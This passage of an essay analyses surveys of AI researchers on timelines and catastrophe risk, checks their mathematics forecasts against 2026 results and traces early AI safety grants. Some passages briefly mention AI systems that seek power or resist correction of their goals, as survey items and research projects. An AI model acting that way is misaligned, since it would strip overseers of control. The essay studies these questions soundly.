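The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To check whether sceptics were less likely to respond, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people who had not answered, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three of them then answered. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group had, and Müller and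 Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents were sceptics.

They were right to check, and they admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. It provides almost no evidence, because the 25 who refused twice are the people most likely to share Dreyfus's opinion.

Among Müller and Bostrom's four groups, those with higher response rates were also more alarmed. The AGI conferences ranked first on both response rate and average probability of catastrophe, followed by the philosophy conference, the most-cited authors and the Greek association. If more worried people were also more likely to respond within each group, the survey overstated the concern. However, there are only four groups, and the people at the conferences knew Müller and Bostrom, which could explain their higher response rates.

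### Walsh compares experts with the public

Toby Walsh, who had helped present the weapons letter in 2015, criticized both surveys in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading experts, and that the largest group came from the AGI conferences, where people might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. He found Etzioni's question ambiguous and its four options too coarse.

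In January and February 2017, Walsh got answers from 200 authors at two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. He compared their answers with those of 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. He was mainly interested in jobs, and asked everyone which of 70 occupations automation would put at risk within two decades. The AI experts named 31 on average, the robotics experts 29 and the readers 36.5. Walsh then asked when HLMI would arrive, using Müller and Bostrom's definition. The table compares the median answers in his survey with those in theirs.

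| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (Walsh) | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts (Walsh) | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation (Walsh) | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| All respondents (Müller and Bostrom) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Most-cited authors (Müller and Bostrom) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The experts in Walsh's survey expected high-level machine intelligence more than two decades later than the readers did. The forecasts of Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole were closer to the readers' than to the experts'. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared, and that researchers should dampen expectations to avoid another AI winter.

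Walsh's explanation probably accounts for only part of the gap between the two surveys. If respondents from the AGI conferences had caused all of it, the most-cited authors should have agreed with his AI experts, but they gave earlier dates at every probability level, by nearly forty years at 90 per cent. With only 29 people in that group, the difference could be due to chance. The forms also differed, since Müller and Bostrom let people enter any year, whereas Walsh offered a list that ended with 2100, "after 2100" and "never". The experts' dates of 2109 and 2118 are later than any year on his list, so they are best read as "some time after 2100".

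Walsh does not give a response rate for his experts. He sent questionnaires to robotics researchers until he had at least 100 replies, so his figures don't allow even the rough calculation that Etzioni's do. The readers he surveyed were also unrepresentative of the general public. Eighty-five per cent had a degree, and all of them had just been offered an article that described a program beating top poker players and discussed how many jobs machines might take. That could easily have made HLMI seem nearer.

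Walsh did not ask his experts about catastrophe. People who dismiss the danger can sometimes use the experts' caution about dates to support their view, but Russell had shown the same caution when he ticked "more than 25 years".

### What people could fairly say

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave, on average, an 8 per cent chance that human-level AI would end in existential catastrophe. This figure fits both the 2009 panel's view that the radical outcomes were unlikely and Huw Price's argument that an unlikely risk can still be far too large to ignore. Hardly anyone in either camp quoted it honestly in 2015, though both could have.

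Of the 80 AAAI fellows who replied to Etzioni's poll, 74 did not expect superintelligence within 25 years, though 54 of those thought it would come eventually. This was good evidence against the claim, made in some newspapers, that experts expected superintelligence soon, but not against Bostrom's argument. In Walsh's survey, several hundred AI and robotics researchers expected high-level machine intelligence decades later than educated non-experts did.

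All three surveys found a wide spread of opinion on dates. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* concluded that "the world's leading experts disagree, so we simply don't know". That is a fair reading, and it counts against Andrew Ng's estimate of hundreds of years as much as against anyone who was sure of 2040.

None of the three surveys asked researchers what worried them. Karanam reports that, much later, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and got answers very different from the headlines about existential threat. The wording may matter as much as the sample size, because an open question doesn't suggest an answer, whereas Müller and Bostrom's list of outcomes did. But the answers to an open question show what people think of first, and a researcher who is most worried about surveillance may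 also put the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent.

The surveys also can't show whether the famous warnings changed anyone's mind, because they put different questionnaires to different people. The median date was 2050 for the most-cited authors, surveyed before the warnings, and 2061 for Walsh's AI experts, surveyed after them, but this difference doesn't establish that researchers had become more cautious. Müller and Bostrom had suggested repeating their exact questionnaire later to see how opinion moved. Walsh reused their definition and their question about dates, but not their question about whether the outcome would be good or bad, which was the issue on which the outsiders had been trying to influence opinion.

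## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and its repeats

Several hundred machine learning researchers had given their views on the danger itself before Walsh questioned his experts. Katja Grace, who had worked through Bostrom's book in public, surveyed them in May and June 2016 with Owain Evans, Allan Dafoe, John Salvatier and Baobao Zhang. The team reported its main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Besides asking when AI would outperform humans, the five asked researchers what they thought of Russell's argument, how much priority society should give safety research, and whether public worry about AI came from misunderstanding it. Grace has since repeated the survey three times, which makes it the best record of how opinion in the field has changed.

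### Who answered in 2016

The five wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21 per cent) replied. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the survey's content, so it revealed less about the survey than Müller and Bostrom's had.

To keep the survey to about 12 minutes, the organisers gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. This left fewer answers to each question, though it didn't favour any opinion. There were 167 answers on the priority of safety research, 118 on misunderstandings, and between 24 and 52 on each of the narrower forecasts. With 167 answers, a share of about half can easily be off by seven or eight percentage points by chance.

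The organisers also looked up a sample of people who had not replied. Respondents had about 2,740 citations on average, compared with 4,528 for non-respondents, and had spent 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1. The paper describes these differences as small, but respondents had about 40 per cent fewer citations. Among respondents, however, neither citations nor seniority predicted when they expected human-level AI.

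The organisers were closer to the worried side than to the sceptics. Dafoe and Russell jointly replied to Etzioni that November, the Future of Life Institute helped pay for the work, and the organisers thanked Bostrom in the paper for inspiring it. These ties may have influenced which questions respondents saw, though they could not change the answers respondents chose.

### An important problem, but not for today

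Respondents read an extract from Russell's 2014 text on badly specified objectives and answered three questions about it. A separate question dealt with safety research in general. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording, and the paper gives the answers:

| Question | Lowest answer | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem: 11% | Not important: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Very important: 34% | Among the most important in the field: 5% |
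| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | As valuable: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | Much less: 5% | Less: 6% | About the same: 41% | More: 35% | Much more: 12% |

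Readers could interpret this table in two ways. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace and Salvatier belonged to, announced "broad support" among researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. The first row fits that interpretation, since a total of 70 per cent thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance. A sceptic could instead have emphasised the second row, where 63 per cent thought work on the problem was less valuable than work on other problems in AI.

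If 70 per cent of respondents called the problem important and 63 per cent called work on it less valuable, at least 33 per cent gave both answers, because the two shares add up to 133. Ng and LeCun took roughly this position in public. Another 30 per cent rejected the problem outright. Difficulty doesn't explain the reluctance to value this work, since slightly more respondents thought the problem harder than average than thought it easier.

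The second row is also less negative than it looks. In any field, about half the problems must be less valuable than the typical one, and researchers tend to work on those they value. It is fairly surprising that more than a third of machine learning authors ranked this problem as at least as valuable as the field's other problems, less than two years after Musk's remark about demons.

The 70 per cent figure, on the other hand, is probably too high. Respondents read Russell's argument but none of the replies to it. Three of the five possible answers were forms of yes, including the middle one, so someone with no settled opinion who picked the middle option counted as a supporter. The share who answered "very important" or higher, 39 per cent, is a safer measure of agreement.

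The question about safety research has a different weakness: it was too broad to show what respondents were worried about. The organisers defined safety research as any AI-related work aimed mainly at reducing risks, and their examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification and policy research as well as long-term existential risk. A researcher who wanted only more interpretable software could ask for more safety research without thinking about superintelligence. The 47 per cent who wanted more were therefore endorsing something close to the open letter of January 2015 rather than Bostrom's book. Still, only 11 per cent wanted less, which suggests that the famous warnings had not made the whole subject disreputable.

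Scott Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, wrote on Slate Star Codex that anyone who says real AI researchers don't believe in safety research was now "just empirically wrong", but that very few of them considered it an emergency. This puzzled him. He estimated that half of the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years, about 40 per cent thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70 per cent accepted Russell's point. He multiplied the three figures and concluded that about 14 per cent believed AI might be soon, superintelligent and hostile, yet only 5 per cent called the problem one of the most important in the field.

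The multiplication works only if the three opinions are unrelated, and Alexander admitted that he had no individual answers to check. A larger problem is that his summary overstates the answers. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10 per cent chance within ten years thinks it will probably not come by then, and calling Russell's problem moderately important is not a prediction of hostile machines. Many respondents could hold all three opinions and reasonably feel no alarm.

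The answers fit Russell's report that his colleagues were privately concerned. But he was describing senior researchers, while most of the survey's respondents were fairly junior, and most ranked work on AI risk below work on other problems.

Respondents were more open to the idea of an intelligence explosion than the AAAI panel of 2009 had been. They read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress might become more than ten times faster within five years. Twelve per cent thought this argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about even, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely. The median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them.

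### What "5 per cent" means

The organisers defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist one day and divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 for "on balance good", 20 for "more or less neutral", 10 for "on balance bad" and 5 for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

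These figures add up to 80, not 100, because each is the median answer to its own part of the question and may come from a different person. Alexander gave the neutral outcome as 40 per cent, which brings the total to 100 but is not in the paper. He also compared these medians with Müller and Bostrom's averages and concluded that the new respondents looked much like the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. That comparison is unreliable because an extreme answer can shift an average without changing the median. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, the median is 5 and the average is 7.2. If the last one changes his answer to 90, the average rises to 21.2 and the median is still 5.

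A median of 5 per cent therefore means that at least half of the respondents gave the worst outcome a chance of 5 per cent or more, not that researchers as a body had calculated the risk. When a later round of the survey produced the same figure, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey behind the headlines. The headlines were partly wrong, because the question covered every extremely bad outcome and used extinction as an example. Grace accepts this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, where she writes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some of them mentioned other disasters in their comments.

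### What researchers thought the public had misunderstood

In one question that came close to being about the outsiders, researchers were asked to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace (2017) reported in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* that most of the 118 people who answered thought the concerns were largely due to misunderstandings. She added that they could still have concerns of their own.

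Seventy-four of them went on to describe the most important misunderstandings. AI Impacts sorted their answers, some of which fell into more than one category:

| Misunderstanding | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away AGI is at the present rate | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control us or come into conflict with us | 11 |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
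| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 |
| Expecting humans to become obsolete | 7 |
| Taking too much from fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Relying on poor reporting | 5 |
| Wrongly equating intelligence with something else | 4 |
| Underestimating systemic social risks | 2 |
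| Overestimating the distance to strong AI | 2 |
| Other ignorance of AI | 4 |
| Other | 12 |

The most common complaint was that general AI was still far off. Grace thought that the first, third and fourth categories in the table amounted to one opinion. In her summary, AI in 2016 looked impressive in a few examples, but those examples were much of what it could do, and it often failed on slight variations of them. Going from there to a machine that could manage even the life of a rat seemed wildly ambitious. She took this seriously and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought.

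But she also suspected that the respondents had misunderstood the people they disagreed with. In her experience, AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so when they meet someone who is worried, they infer that this person expects dangerous AI soon. Her suspicion is consistent with Bostrom's argument, which never depended on an early date. The complaints about sentience and about machines going outside their programming don't apply to him or to Russell either, though they do apply to a lot of the press coverage and to what people might have imagined when they heard Musk talk about demons.

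The phrase "people's concerns" was too vague to show which concerns the respondents had in mind. Grace pointed out that it covers both Russell's worry about optimisation and reporters' worries about "killer sex robots". Seven people mentioned fiction and five mentioned bad reporting, but AI Impacts has no category for celebrities or unqualified speakers. That is weak evidence that researchers did not blame Hawking or Musk, because the question was about what people got wrong, not who had misled them. A question that named the outsiders would have been far more useful, but nobody seems to have asked a large sample one.

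### How much the wording mattered

The organisers suspected that the form of a question would affect the answers, so they asked about dates in several ways. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until machines would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of doing something. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the median respondent in the first group put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 40 years away, while the median in the second group was only a 30 per cent chance within 40 years.

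A second comparison produced a much bigger gap. Some respondents forecast HLMI, which the survey defined by tasks, and others forecast the "full automation of labour", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation can't come after HLMI. Yet the combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 45 years, and full automation a 50 per cent chance within 122. The median probability of arrival within twenty years was 10 per cent for HLMI and 0.01 per cent for full automation.

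The respondents who forecast full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs made them notice difficulties that are easy to miss when thinking about "every task". In 2016, researchers' forecasts for human-level AI depended heavily on how they were asked. Forecasts also differed by region, with respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expecting HLMI in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expecting it in 74.

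Estimates of the probability of disaster may be just as unstable. In a later study by other researchers, members of the public estimated AI's existential risk to be nearly a million times lower after they had seen the chances of unlikely events, such as dying by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. She argues that someone who means a tiny probability would enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That seems right for the median, but people still treat the 5 per cent as a measurement.

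Such effects distort the answers in any one year more than the change between years. If a question inflates the answers by the same amount every time, the difference between two years is still accurate. So comparing rounds is more informative than looking at any single one.

### The repeats of 2022 and 2023

Grace ran the survey again in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the full results and compared all three rounds.

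| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Respondents (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
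| Share who want society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The organisers kept most of the questions and added some new ones. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the two original conferences (NIPS had become NeurIPS). In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and paid respondents $50. Researchers from the original conferences answered much as the full sample did, so the change probably matters little. For half of the 2023 respondents, the organisers included work on bias among the examples of safety research, which made no difference to the answers.

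The clearest change is in the last row. The gap between the 2016 and 2022 shares was 19 points. With 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, the standard error of that difference is about five points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to which respondents happened to get the question. Respondents also rated Russell's problem as more important over time. In 2016, 39 per cent called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field. By 2023 that share was 54 per cent, made up of 41 per cent who chose the first answer and 13 per cent who chose the second. The share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33 to 57 per cent.

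By then, respondents rated the value of work on Russell's problem more highly than in 2016, but they still did not generally think it was more valuable than work on other problems.

The median probability given to the worst outcome stayed at 5 per cent throughout, but individual answers changed considerably. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, lined up every individual answer from 2016 and 2022 and noticed a "new big black bar of doom" at the end of the 2022 row, representing people who gave the worst outcome a very high probability. This shift had partly reversed by 2023, when the average probability had fallen from 14 per cent to 9 per cent and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent had fallen from 48 per cent to 38 per cent.

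Between those two rounds, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two widely signed letters warned of AI's dangers, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers moved their date for HLMI 13 years earlier, but their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell. We can't know how that estimate would have changed without the publicity, but the results are a reason not to assume that more public alarm, or even faster progress, makes researchers more pessimistic.

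Respondents in 2023 also rated eleven possible harms, and the results give some support to the people who thought talk of superintelligence focused on the wrong risks. The most common concern was the spread of false information, which 86 per cent thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern alone, behind dangers such as government control of populations, inequality and bias. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The only trait they gave less than an even chance was taking actions to gain power, the behaviour that Bostrom's third step predicts.

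In 2022, 59 per cent of respondents thought that people's concerns were due to misunderstandings almost entirely or to a large extent, and in 2023, 55 per cent did. Yet 70 per cent of respondents in 2023 wanted more safety research. Because the organisers assigned questions at random, both 2023 figures estimate opinion in the same group, and at least a quarter of that group must have held both views. It would therefore often have been wrong to assume that a researcher who scorned the headlines opposed safety research.

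### Who stayed away

Critics have objected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. In the FAQ, Grace replies that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of passion for the subject, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5 per cent.

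This largely rules out the idea that enthusiasts produced the figure. It is weaker evidence about sceptics who did not take part, since 85 per cent of the people contacted did not answer. In the 2024 round, Grace gave them a link where they could explain why. Twelve people used it, and two of them cited the consequences they expected from such research, including more attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Hubert Dreyfus had refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire in much the same spirit. Twelve responses are too few to show how common such objections were.

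Other teams have found broadly similar opinions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers in which 36 per cent of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of about 6,300 people responded, so the low response rate is a more serious weakness here. The survey holds the same lesson for both camps, since a large minority of respondents took the possibility seriously but a majority did not find it plausible.

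### No measurement from before the warnings

The rise from 49 to 70 per cent is weak evidence that the outsiders eventually won the argument, because the first of these surveys took place two years after Hawking's article and no earlier one is comparable. Müller and Bostrom had surveyed different groups of people and did not ask how much priority safety research deserved. A survey taken before the outsiders' warnings could not have asked about Russell's argument in the same words, because he published them in November 2014, after Musk's remark about the demon.

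The 2016 survey found that 49 per cent of machine learning authors wanted more safety research, but it cannot show whether the warnings raised or lowered that share. The result would have been the same if the share had risen from 30 per cent in early 2014 or fallen from 60 per cent.

Nearly all of the later rise came before August 2022, so ChatGPT and the letters of 2023 can't have caused it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and a strong majority of them already favoured prioritising safety research. Their median probability of an extremely bad result was 2 per cent, lower than in 2016 or 2022. Researchers seem to have come round to safety research without becoming more afraid of extinction, which fits the broad definition of safety research.

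The surveys also do not show individuals changing their minds. The 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, so about half had entered it in 2018 or later. These newer researchers were not among the colleagues of Ng and LeCun who were annoyed by Musk's warnings in 2014. Many were probably students then, and could have heard about AI risk before they learned any machine learning.

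Experienced researchers answered only a little differently from respondents as a whole. Among all respondents, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 per cent or more. The figure was 51 per cent among those with at least ten years in their field, who had entered it before the warnings, and 48 per cent among those with at least twenty. If the experienced researchers had once been much more dismissive, many of them had changed their minds, but there is no record of what they would have said in 2013.

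### Newer surveys

A fourth round followed in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", continuing the shift towards earlier dates.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The nearest question in Grace's 2023 survey was about which rate of progress would make researchers most optimistic for humanity. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower rate than the current one, 27 per cent the current rate and 39 per cent a faster one. The two questions differ too much to measure a trend. Even so, majority support for a slowdown in any sample of researchers is striking, given that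 in 2017 Brooks thought Musk's proposal to slow every company at once was nonsensical.

### Two forecasts checked against 2026

Respondents in 2016 also made forecasts for 32 specific AI achievements, two of them in mathematics. One was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, including coming up with the theorems. The other was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest whose very difficult problems have known solutions. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of the first within 43.4 years, or by about 2059, and of the second within 33.8 years, or by about 2050. Respondents who were given fixed dates and asked for probabilities gave each a median chance of 5 per cent within ten years.

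Ten years later, AI was settling famous open problems. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient approximation, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*.

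Then, on 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's article that month, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

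These results are much more difficult than the 2016 question required. Whether they meet its other conditions is more debatable. Alpöge guided the approach much of the way, so his proof was not autonomous, and all three results answer questions that people had posed. But the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. It would be hard to argue in December 2026 that publishable theorems fail that test. In late November, Aaronson wrote that using AI for such results had become standard.

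The Putnam forecast has done no better. Grace and colleagues note that a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, eight years into a forecast of nearly 34 years. AI systems can now resolve questions that no mathematician could answer, so it would be surprising if they took until 2050 to match the best undergraduates on problems with known solutions.

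Even in 2023, researchers did not foresee AI's progress in mathematics. That year Grace added a question about AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem, without further human help. Respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about twenty years before it could solve such a problem or prove publishable theorems. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for most tasks moved earlier, but in a direct comparison the date for theorems hardly changed.

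These two forecasts were the worst failures on the list, so they make the list as a whole look worse than it was. Only 31 people had given a forecast for theorems and 45 for the Putnam. Events given a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, and a few surprises among 32 forecasts are normal. On other tasks the researchers were too optimistic. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, and in 2023 they still placed this in the coming decade. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. The researchers had misjudged which tasks would be hard, expecting AI to manage laundry nearly forty years before mathematics.

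### What this does to the objection from distance

The objection that dangerous AI was too far away to work on depends on a forecast, and the surveys show that such forecasts were unreliable. The predicted date for full human-level AI changed by about 77 years when the question was worded differently, and by 13 years between surveys fourteen months apart. The forecast for when AI would prove publishable theorems, a subject many machine learning researchers understand well, was about 33 years too late.

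Errors of that size matter to anyone who wants to postpone safety work until HLMI is closer. Suppose that making AI safe takes twenty years, and that researchers plan to begin twenty years before HLMI becomes as likely as not. The 2022 survey's date of 2060 would let them wait until 2040, but the 2023 survey's date of 2047 would require them to start in 2027. Little more than a year after the 2022 survey, someone relying on it would have lost thirteen of the eighteen years they had planned to wait.

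Ng's estimate of hundreds of years was much longer than even the combined forecast of 2016, which gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 50 per cent chance by 2061. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, as a 10 per cent forecast would suggest. But researchers who together gave it a one-in-ten chance within a decade did not consider it as remote as overpopulation on Mars, the comparison Ng had used.

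None of this proves that the distance was short. A machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis cannot necessarily do every task a person can, and experts in 2026 still disagree about when a machine will. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 poll on when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming that it happens within the century. The panel answered before most of that year's mathematical results, and its forecast could be too early or too late by as much as the earlier forecasts about theorems were.

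Ng's other reason was that he did not know how to do useful work on the problem, and a wrong forecast doesn't refute that. Whether useful work was possible in 2016 has to be judged from what safety researchers produced, not from surveys of opinion.

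## Funding, hiring and publications in safety research

In 2014, almost everyone paid to study existential risk from AI worked at one of two small organisations, MIRI in California and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Together they spent an estimated $1.75 million that year, according to Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017). For 2016 he counted more than 50 organisations with safety programmes and put their spending at perhaps $6.6 million. Musk paid for a large part of that increase, but some of the others behind it had started before he or Hawking made their best-known warnings.

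### Where Musk's ten million dollars went

Musk announced his gift on 15 January 2015, four days after the Future of Life Institute released its open letter. Most of the money was for technical AI research, and the rest was for subjects such as economics and law, according to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Musk advised. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", Musk said, adding that he agreed with them. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that this agreement had moved Musk to give.

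Kumar was writing for the institute that received the money, and the letter can't have been Musk's only reason for giving it, because he had been publicly alarmed for months. Still, influence ran in both directions, since Musk, the most famous outsider, cited researchers' signatures on a mild letter as his reason for funding the research.

Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $105 million in total. On 1 July the institute chose 37, or about one in eight. Under the conditions on Musk's money, only $6 million could go to this first round, and the institute had to pay that out in equal parts over three years. This made it hard to spend the whole sum on one- or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that then shared staff with the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that this filled the gap and paid for good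 proposals that the institute would otherwise have had to reject.

The Future of Life Institute reported awarding $7.1 million, but the 37 amounts listed in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.7 million. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million. The table uses the amounts listed in the annual report.

| Recipients | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
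| Research projects led by university AI faculty | 14 | $2.7 million | 40% |
| Other research projects | 18 | $2.1 million | 31% |
| Bostrom's new research centre | 1 | $1.5 million | 22% |
| Workshops, conferences and teaching | 4 | $0.4 million | 7% |

The first row is a rough count because it depends on a judgment about who works mainly on AI. It includes Russell, Selman, Wooldridge, Daniel Weld and Percy Liang. It also includes Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, then presidents of the field's two main societies, AAAI and IJCAI respectively, and Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president. These people were among the most established researchers in AI, but only five or six of the fourteen worked mainly on machine learning, and some of those had only recently become professors.

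Deep learning, which had caused the excitement in the field, was nearly absent. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks, for a Georgia Tech project on predicting when such a network will be wrong. GiveWell's staff noticed the gap and reported that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, for reasons they never learned. Deep learning researchers may have disliked the subject or the donor. But the organisers had also told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and had capped university overheads at 15 per cent. Google and Facebook were trying to hire these researchers, who may not have thought a small grant was worth a long application.

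The largest grant, more than a fifth of the money, went from one outsider, Musk, to another, Bostrom. Bostrom said there had been much talk about the future of AI and that Musk had "characteristically" decided to do something about it, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*.

Most of the projects were about machines that researchers could build or nearly build, and only two of the 37 titles contain the word "superintelligence". According to the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Dietterich wanted a system to rule out unsafe actions before looking for the most useful one, and to ask people for help when it met something its designers had not foreseen. Owain Evans at Oxford wanted programs to infer what people value from their choices. Existing methods assumed that people choose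 perfectly, so a program that watched someone procrastinate would conclude that they preferred to leave the work unfinished. In one of the more speculative projects, a MIRI team planned toy models of an agent with no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting its goals.

### Whether the grants brought in new people

Three of the grantees gave reasons in the institute's press release. Dietterich described his project as part of AI's progression from problems where everything is known, such as chess, to problems with known uncertainties, and now to "unknown unknowns". Veloso welcomed the chance to work on making robots' decisions transparent. Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international research funding. These are ordinary reasons for taking a grant. None of the three mentioned Musk's fears or Bostrom's book, but this doesn't prove much, because researchers quoted in a funder's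 press release naturally talk about their research.

Etopia News (2015) reported that Dietterich also welcomed the programme on behalf of AAAI, saying that many recipients were members and that one of the association's purposes was to promote the responsible use of AI. For some recipients, the grants funded an existing interest. Dietterich had taken part in AAAI's panel on long-term risks in 2009, and Weld had written about the safety of software agents in 1994.

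GiveWell's staff thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. They were not neutral judges. They disclosed that one of the people running the competition was a friend and former colleague of a GiveWell analyst who took part in the decision, and that MIRI's former director now worked for GiveWell. But their admission that some of the money may have made no difference is more believable because it went against their interest.

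The grants were also small, averaging about $149,000 for each of the 32 research projects. Many ran for two or three years, so a typical grant provided $50,000 to $75,000 a year, which might support one doctoral student or part of a postdoctoral researcher's salary. That was enough to start a young researcher on the subject but too little to change what a professor's laboratory worked on.

Farquhar estimated that universities spent nothing on technical safety research in 2014 or 2015 and $1.2 million in 2016, most of it from these grants. He counted only work that people called AI safety, and some of the grantees had surely done similar research before under other names. With that reservation, this is the clearest case in which an outsider's money was decisive, because it funded the first competition for academic grants in the subject. Nobody else was offering anything like it in January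 2015.

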